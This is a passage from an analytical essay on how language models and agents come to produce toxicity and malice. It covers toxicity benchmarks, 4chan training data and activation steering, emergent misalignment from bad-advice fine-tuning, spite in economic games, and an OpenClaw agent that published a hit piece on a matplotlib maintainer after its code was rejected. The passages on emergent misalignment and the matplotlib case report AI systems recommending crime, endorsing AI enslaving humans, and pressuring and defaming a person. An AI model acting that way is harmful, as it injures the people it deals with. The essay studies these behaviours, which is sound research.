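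Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of the harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The rate for a single continuation is much lower. If every prompt were equally risky, a 50% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries would mean a 2.7% chance per try. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average is somewhat higher. Like Cicero's developers, the researchers excluded the least likely words, which probably removed some rare insults.

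Gehman and colleagues then changed one of the models, GPT-2, in several ways. The table shows how often each version wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained further on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Original, with a list of banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

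Comparing the second and third rows comes close to a controlled test of copying, since the two versions differ mainly in whose writing they learned from last. The cleaner version still turned abusive fairly often, perhaps because the second round of training didn't erase what it had learned in the first. Banning words helped little, which suggests much of the abuse used ordinary words.

Not all of this text was aggression. When the researchers checked 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective API on 80%. Such detectors also tend to overestimate toxicity in text that merely mentions a minority. Some of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark, so the models may have been writing an angry character's words. A character's threat isn't aimed at the reader, though it would still be unwelcome in a customer service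 reply.

The dataset also can't show whether the models were ruder than people, because the researchers deliberately collected far more toxic sentences than the web contains. But *RealToxicityPrompts* does show much more abuse after toxic prompts than after other prompts, and *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, found that toxicity in the model's output closely followed toxicity in the prompt. Both results are what we would expect from the example of the abusive 2%.

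Companies usually turn a base model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, and by preference tuning, which trains it on judgements of which of two answers is better. No comparable toxicity scores from before and after tuning seem to be public for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model's average toxicity on Gehman and colleagues' prompts fell only from 31 out of 100 to 28 with supervised fine-tuning and to 30 with preference tuning. The tuning data taught the model to follow instructions in general and did not focus on abuse.

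Larger tuned models do well on a different test, in which they answer open-ended questions and the malicious answers are counted. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, gave this test to four publicly available chat models after training them further on sound advice. Based on the percentages they report, about three of 2,880 answers were malicious. In this test models replied to a user, whereas in the toxicity tests they finished someone else's sentence, so the figures can't be compared directly. Together, the results suggest that tuning changes how a model behaves as an assistant more than it changes what the model can write.

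### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues tested adding abusive text to the training data, although leaving it out seems the obvious way to keep models from copying abuse. They trained models of about one billion parameters from scratch on the same filtered web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts from the collection that Kilcher had used. The share of 4chan ranged from none to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two models trained at each share.

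As the cloning argument predicts, base models trained on a larger share of 4chan data were more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. But they were also easier to detoxify. The table gives average toxicity on 3,000 prompts sampled from ToxiGen, a dataset in which many prompts contain hateful remarks about minorities.

| Treatment after training | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
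| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means changing the model's internal activity while it writes. Li and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from non-toxic text using the activity of each small component. They then picked 30 components and pushed their activity in the non-toxic direction as the model chose each word.

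They explain this by the number of concepts a network has to store, which far exceeds its number of dimensions, so concepts share directions. A concept that is rare in the data tends to share a direction with common ones, and suppressing it also disturbs those. With more examples, its direction overlaps less with the others. In a toy network, the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of a rare pattern. In the language models, the classifiers were on average only about one percentage point more accurate with 4chan in the data, but the number of highly accurate components, which are the ones used for steering, also grew.

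The strong-steering row makes the method look better than it is, because strong steering made the model trained with 4chan data worse at predicting ordinary text. Its prediction loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the other model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. The fairest comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the other model with strong steering. The 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and predicted text better (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88), so its lower toxicity doesn't depend on the damage done by strong steering.

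Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the model trained with 4chan data and 46% for the model trained without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The reduction in toxicity also shrank when 4chan made up much more than 10% of the training data. The researchers say that developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment, and 10% may not suit a model hundreds of times larger.

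This complicates the advice to delete taunts from the recordings used to train game clones. Deletion should work for a gesture that needs a particular sequence of keys. It works less well for insults, which people can assemble from ordinary words, and the model trained without 4chan data still scored 41. When complete deletion isn't possible, a clone trained on many taunts may be easier to correct than one trained on a few. This would fit with how hard it is to tune away a taunt that appears in only 1% of an agent's runs.

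### Malice from bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, to answer programming requests with insecure code. The training examples contained no threats or insults, but the trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

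Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice has the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer and two kinds of wrong answer to each question. They then trained copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer, and asked them 44 unrelated questions. The copies trained on correct answers stayed harmless, but a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when asked how to make money quickly.

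This malice is gratuitous by the definition used here, because it doesn't help the user and the training had rewarded only bad advice about cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is a side effect. A model can learn to give bad car advice by acquiring a narrow habit or by acting more like a bad character, and either change makes the training answers more likely. The bad character also has opinions about money, power and people, which the model expresses when asked.

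Wang and colleagues also produced malice by retraining a model with reward alone. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. They therefore suggest that broad malice is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. Some of the retrained models' outputs mentioned a persona, such as a "bad boy persona". Because o3-mini had first learned from human text, this result is not evidence that agents trained only on reward become malicious.

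Emergently misaligned models also respond with far more malice to some questions than to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted which questions these would be from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. This again suggests that the training draws on something already in the model.

### A toxic persona and where it comes from

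Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This second network breaks GPT-4o's activity down into a few "features" from a set of 2.1 million, many of which match a recognisable topic or style. The team listed the features that had become more active after the bad training and tested 1,000 of them by strengthening or weakening each one.

One feature had the strongest effect. When the researchers turned it up in the original GPT-4o, which had received no bad training, the model answered like a comically evil character. Turning it down in the malicious copies made them behave much better. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". It was also active on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by asking it to play a character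 that has no rules. Several of the other influential features responded to sarcasm and satire.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on the four public chat models. Training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of their answers malicious. Turning up a single feature in one model without this training raised the rate to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated the most influential features and found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, fan pages about characters, and angry opinion posts.

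An agent trained to imitate *Counter-Strike* players learns from people who really did taunt someone, but a language model also learns from novelists and fans who describe cruelty without practising it. Its malicious answers may therefore come as much from fictional villains as from real abuse, which could explain why they are so theatrical.

These results are also evidence about whether a clone copies a motive or only separate acts. If the network had only memorised insults, turning up a single feature should not make it start recommending bank robbery. The change spreads across so many subjects that it suggests the network represents a type of character and can extend that character's conduct to new situations. But a network could represent a character without having that character's desires, as a novelist can.

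### Whether tuning removes copied malice

Tuning leaves the capacity for malice in place, because researchers could bring it out of well-behaved models without further training. When Vetter and colleagues turned up randomly chosen features in three of the models, malicious answers averaged 0.2% or less, so the malice is not a general side effect of tampering with the network. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as malicious as the ordinary version. If tuning had removed the malice, the ordinary version should have been harder to corrupt. Under reward training, however, the safety-trained version of o3-mini became less malicious than the version without safety training, so tuning does offer some protection.

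The malice is also easy to suppress. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's rate of malicious answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal by the end of the retraining.

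An experiment by Vetter and colleagues is evidence against the idea that models become malicious simply by copying human text. They took 1,000 of the human-written web pages that most strongly matched a villainous feature, tidied them up, paired each with a suitable question, and trained the models on them. The models became incoherent more often than malicious, and no more than 5% of their answers were malicious. When the models were trained instead on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes, up to 11% of their answers were malicious and they stayed mostly coherent. Similar material based on random web pages had less effect, so the villainous content did contribute.

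The human pages may have failed because web pages don't read like an assistant's replies, or because model-written text has some other property that matters. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the new training links a character the model already knows to its role as the assistant. If so, more examples of human villains add little, since the model has already read plenty of them, while examples of a villain answering questions in an assistant's style teach the model to play that character as the assistant. But their method only identifies pages that resemble the feature. It doesn't show that the model learned the feature from such pages, and the researchers didn't have access to the models' real training data.

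Removing the capacity might not be desirable either. A model that could not represent a villain would write poor thrillers, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on more 4chan data were better at recognising toxic text. Suppression is enough for most purposes as long as it lasts, but retraining could undo it. Developers retrain models for ordinary reasons, and some of the examples they use will be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, broad malice appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona became more active at 5%, before any malicious answers appeared, so developers could use this increase as an early warning.

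A direct test of whether the malice comes from human writing would be to train two base models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with villains, abuse and cruel sarcasm removed. Researchers would tune both models to be polite, then train them on the same bad medical advice. If only the first model became malicious, the removed text was the source of the malice. If both did, models can probably learn what a malicious character is like from milder material, and filtering the data would not be enough. Vetter and colleagues considered an experiment of this kind but did not have enough computing time.

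## Hostility and spite in language-model agents

A chat model can insult the person it is talking to, but language-model agents that act on their own have also broken promises, refused to cooperate and published an attack on someone. In economic games, most of the harm they do earns them something or looks like a mistake. Hostile posts on social networks built for agents are harder to interpret, because people set up the accounts and may write some of the posts themselves. An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

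### Harm at the agent's own expense

Economists test people for spite by letting them pay to destroy someone else's earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), for example, the targets were people who could have earned their bonus by looking up a language model's answer. Few researchers seem to have given language models the same choice.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures behavior close to spite. Nine models played six one-shot games in which they could break a public promise. The paper counts a lie as sabotage if it lowered both the model's own payoff and the group's. In five-player games, the average sabotage rate ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 13%.

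Two of the six games account for about nine-tenths of the sabotage, and no model sabotaged others in the diner's dilemma, where a group splits the bill equally and each member chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. A spiteful model should sabotage others in any game where it loses little by doing so, so this pattern looks more like confusion about particular games than general spite. However, the amount a model lost by harming others also varied between games.

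Some of the sabotage may have been a bad gamble. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing, and anyone who holds back gains one point if somebody else volunteers. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses five points. A model that promises to volunteer and then holds back may be gambling on another player volunteering. If nobody does, the model loses points along with everyone else, and its broken promise counts as sabotage.

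Models also misread payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in Vietnamese, with payoffs scaled down to a tenth of their original size. The aim was to keep penalties low, but the model apparently misunderstood the numbers and maximized the penalties instead. Anyone who saw only its moves might have thought it was trying to hurt both players.

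Costly punishment is harder to interpret, because the victim has done something to provoke it. In one game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the model and its partner each start with 100 points and can give the other 50, which the game doubles. The model gives and the partner doesn't, so the model has 50 points and the partner 200. The model can then give up six points to remove 30 of the partner's. The game ends there, so the punishment can't improve the partner's later behaviour.

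A model that gives up points to punish its partner could be following a rule of retaliation, acting out of spite or trying to reduce inequality, since the punishment narrows the gap from 150 points to 126. Researchers could partly separate these motives by also offering the choice after the partner has given 50 points, which would leave both players with 150. A model that was retaliating or trying to reduce inequality would then keep its points, while a spiteful one might still punish.

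The ultimatum game raises a similar problem. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer costs both players money, but it may be a protest against unfairness rather than spite. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3's behaviour in this game changed with the prompt. A variant in which chance sets the split would help show why a model rejects low offers. If it rejected them only when the proposer had chosen the split, it would be punishing the choice, not just objecting to the result.

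### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

In another experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 seemed to hold a grudge. It played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. GPT-4's partner was scripted to defect in the first round and cooperate in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. The result held when the researchers reordered or renamed the options and when they described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins.

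However, refusing to forgive this partner earned more points. Suppose two cooperators earn three points each, two defectors earn one each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns five while the cooperator gets nothing. Over the last nine rounds, a player who forgives the partner earns 27 points, and one who keeps defecting earns 45. The harm is therefore instrumental by the definition used here.

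Two variations are also evidence against a grudge. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first, before the partner had done anything. When they told it instead that its partner sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round, whereas under a completely rigid rule of retaliation this information would have made no difference. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes.

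Self-interest doesn't explain everything GPT-4 did. A purely selfish player who knows that the game lasts ten rounds should defect from the start, whereas GPT-4 was especially likely to defect after the other player had. This resembles "grim trigger", the strategy of cooperating until the first betrayal and never again. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) notes that people's strategies often resemble grim trigger or tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. GPT-4 could have learned this pattern from human behaviour or from the many textbooks that describe it. Copying people doesn't always make a model harsher, since the three older models tested in *Nicer Than Humans* cooperated more than people do.

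Lowering the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from five points to two would distinguish the explanations. The defector would then earn one point less per round than if it had cooperated, and its partner would earn three less. A self-interested model should forgive the scripted partner, while one that follows grim trigger should keep defecting. A spiteful model might defect even against a partner that had never defected. Researchers would have to retrain a reward-only agent for this test, but not a language model, because the payoffs are in its prompt.

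In tournaments described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini model was also unforgiving, but it responded to incentives. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini returned to cooperation only 3.4% of the time after its opponent betrayed it. The rate fell to 1.7% when the chance was 25%, and at 75% Gemini always defected. A selfish player should also cooperate less when the game will probably end soon, because cooperation is then worth less.

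When the game had a 10% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 20.2% of the time after successfully betraying its opponent, about six times as often as after being betrayed. This could reflect a rule of retaliation, or a prediction that an opponent who has betrayed once will do so again. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, the opposite of what self-interest predicts.

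Results like these do not show that a model has a fixed character, because a model that looks vengeful in one version of a game may look generous in another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models in five languages and multiplied every payoff by the same number, which shouldn't affect a rational player. The models' cooperation changed anyway, often in opposite directions. With no payoff above one, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

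### Toxic posts on the agents' own networks

On Chirper.ai, a social network for language-model accounts, people create characters that then post and reply by themselves. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) scored the posts with a toxicity detector, and over 97% of the content fell below the 50% threshold, the same one Gehman and colleagues used. A small proportion of accounts produced a considerable amount of the toxic material. The paper links their influence to "specific prompt rules", so some of the hostility probably came from how people had set up the characters.

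A later study of the same network, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), found that toxicity was more widespread. It counted 9,813 accounts with at least one toxic post, and most of the toxic content came from accounts that were only moderately toxic. Research on human networks had found the same pattern. But a single toxic post is enough for an account to be counted, so accounts that post often are more likely to be included. If each post has a 1% chance of being toxic, an account has a 63% chance of at least one toxic post in its first hundred.

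The later study also found that toxic accounts were less likely to interact mainly with each other than on human networks. Language models readily answer abuse with abuse, so if toxic exchanges were the main source of hostility, one might expect toxic accounts to cluster together. The weaker clustering suggests that the way people set up each character matters more, but it could also mean that the site puts accounts in contact more or less at random.

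Moltbook, a much larger network, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has over two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote in topical forums, and that no human users take part. The site is designed that way, but people influenced the agents considerably.

Security researchers found that only about 17,000 people owned the agents on Moltbook, an average of 88 each, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 137,485 posts from the first nine days and found a daily rhythm that matched the owners' time zones. People could have written the posts, but the rhythm could also arise because many agents run on their owners' computers and stop when the owner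 shuts the machine down. An early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. If that is even roughly right, a hostile post on Moltbook is weak evidence about language models unless researchers can show that an agent wrote it.

Much of the harmful activity also has an obvious purpose. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook and describes two dedicated spam campaigns. Spam usually serves whoever runs the account, so it is instrumental. Insults are better candidates for gratuitous aggression. *Form Without Function* (2026) separates them from spam, in a category covering harassment, hate speech and demeaning language. Two people labelled 44,376 posts, and a program extended the labels to about 394,000 posts and 2.1 million comments.

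*Form Without Function* also found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. People on forums often scold or downvote those who behave badly, sometimes even when doing so harms them, and an agent that copied people faithfully would too. Moltbook's downvote system barely worked, which explains part of the difference, but agents could still have objected in comments. They seem to have copied the way people post more closely than their willingness to punish bad behavior.

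### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work continuously on someone's computer, using tools and online accounts. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it.

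The agent had proposed replacing a function in matplotlib's code with faster alternatives. It changed all 52 uses across 20 files, and the project's automatic checks failed almost immediately. *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog dated 10 February, calmly attributed the failure to the agent's own "blind replacement".

The next day, matplotlib closed the proposal under a rule that bars AI agents from interacting directly with the project. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares the AI policies of several open-source projects, found that only matplotlib's explicitly banned agent accounts and set out consequences. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up the task to give beginners practice, which would be wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile,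 so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping, then linked to it in the discussion of its proposal. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), claimed that people who block valid code because they feel threatened by AI are protecting "their ego". The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, but it kept offering code to other projects.

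With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours after it started.

The agent's owner, or operator, then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's post about this, which the AI Incident Database republished, includes the operator's statement and the SOUL.md file. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often and document its dealings on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", though the context suggests the operator left out a "not".

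After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", but kept it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology from the operator, who called the project a social experiment.

SOUL.md calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, call things out and not let humans or AI bully it. It also tells the agent to prefer charm to cruelty, and its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole". The file contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

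### Prompting, pressure or copied resentment

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. The activity log is good evidence against a person doing the work by hand, since few people could work at regular intervals for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence against the operator ordering or approving the post, since the log would look the same if the operator had sent a single message in the eighth hour telling the agent to retaliate.

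The other evidence that the agent acted alone depends largely on the operator's word. The version of SOUL.md on the agent's blog matched the operator's apart from some missing lines, but the operator could post to the blog too. According to a comment from the agent's account, the operator's advice not to waste effort arguing came only after the incident, but Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. However, an operator who was trolling would probably have wanted more than one attack, and would have had little reason to let the agent apologise.

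People supplied much of what led to the attack, even if nobody ordered it. The operator had given the agent a blog and instructed it to post there, and SOUL.md included an instruction to push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it. If the agent mistook a refusal for bullying, it could have followed these instructions by writing a post like the one it published. The operator did not know where the line "Don't stand down" came from. The agent could have added it during its own edits, perhaps after reading Moltbook, where it spent some time early on.

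The attack could also have been a way to get the code accepted. The agent had shown no hostility when an automatic check rejected its code the day before, and attacked only after a person rejected its code. Public pressure can change a maintainer's decision but not the result of an automatic check. *Two Hours of War* lists next steps that fit this reading, such as watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

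But resentment would produce the same difference, since people get angrier at a person who refuses them than at an error message. Another item on the list, documenting incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights", has little to do with fixing bugs. The list isn't strong evidence of the agent's reasons anyway, because a language model writing as a wronged campaigner would probably include a campaign plan.

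The attack was gratuitous in effect by the definition used here, because it hurt Shambaugh and did nothing to get the code accepted. Many of DORA's attacks in *Diplomacy* were also gratuitous in effect, and were probably miscalculations. The agent's post may have been a miscalculation too, although it had some effect as pressure, since Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

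The main evidence that the agent copied human resentment is the form of the post. People whose work a project rejects sometimes publish long complaints about gatekeepers and their egos, and language models are trained on many of these complaints. SOUL.md could have led the model to write like one of those people, much as training on bad advice can lead a chat model to act like a villain. But the operator switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which one wrote the post, let alone what it was trained on. The form of the post also can't show whether the model wanted to get even with Shambaugh or only continued the story the way such stories usually go.

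Researchers could test these readings by running the same kind of agent many times in a private copy of a software project, with invented people as its only possible targets. In some runs, they would remove the combative lines from SOUL.md. If the attacks stopped, those instructions were probably necessary. In other runs, the project would close permanently along with the proposal, leaving nobody to persuade. If the attacks stopped then, the agent was probably using them to apply pressure. Attacks that continued with both changes in the same run would be the best evidence of copied resentment. If agents attack after only 2% of refusals, researchers would need about 150 runs of each version to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

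### Simulated users who are too polite, or too angry

Social scientists also use language models to simulate social media users, so the models can be compared directly with the people they imitate. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine freely available models answer real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. With the best imitation methods, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%.

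A second classifier, which used measurable features such as word length and the number of emojis, showed which features distinguished the models' replies from human ones. For nearly all the models, a reply's toxicity score was among the most useful features. After Pagan and colleagues improved the prompts, for instance by including ten of the user's own replies, toxicity became more important on X and Reddit but less important on Bluesky.

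Toxicity helps distinguish models from people, but Pagan and colleagues don't say which are more toxic. The models were probably more polite. Models tuned to follow instructions were easier to detect than base models, as one would expect if tuning had removed some ordinary human rudeness. But tuning also gives models stock phrases, which would make them easier to detect too.

The sampling temperature may have added to the politeness. Pagan and colleagues set it to 0.8, and any value below one makes rare outputs, such as insults, even rarer.

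*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared simulated and real replies in political arguments. Models given only minimal information about a user, including political leaning, wrote few toxic replies. Toxicity appeared when the prompt also contained some of the user's real comments, so examples of a person's hostility could make these models hostile. The "exaggeration" in the title is a wider tendency of simulated users to overstate the most noticeable traits of the people they imitate.

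A model can be politer than people on average and still exaggerate the hostility of particular people. The figures below are invented to show how.

| Group | Share of users | Real replies that insult someone | Simulated replies that insult someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly polite users | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| Hostile users | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The simulation is less hostile overall because it leaves out the occasional rudeness of ordinary people, which the prompts do little to elicit. But it portrays hostile users as angrier than they are. A study would therefore find the models too polite if it compared averages, but too aggressive if it looked only at the hostile tenth of users.

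This pattern is plausible for a tuned model, which is polite by default and becomes rude only if something in the prompt leads it to. A few hostile comments can do this, and they can have too much influence if they make up a large part of the model's information about the user. A written description can have the same effect by reducing someone to their most striking trait, since a person described as "combative" may still spend most of the day in ordinary conversation.

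The matplotlib agent's SOUL.md was also a short description of a personality, and a fairly combative one. A simulated user with a similar description would be in the hostile tenth, so the average politeness of simulated users gives little reassurance about agents with instructions like these.

To test whether real simulations follow this pattern, researchers would have to compare each user's toxicity with that of the simulated version, using comments that were not in the prompt. They would also have to sample hostile comments at the rate the user writes them. If one in twenty of a user's comments is abusive and the prompt shows ten, about 40% of prompts will contain at least one abusive comment. The other 60% will make the user look civil, while a prompt with exactly one abusive comment will make them look twice as abusive as they are.
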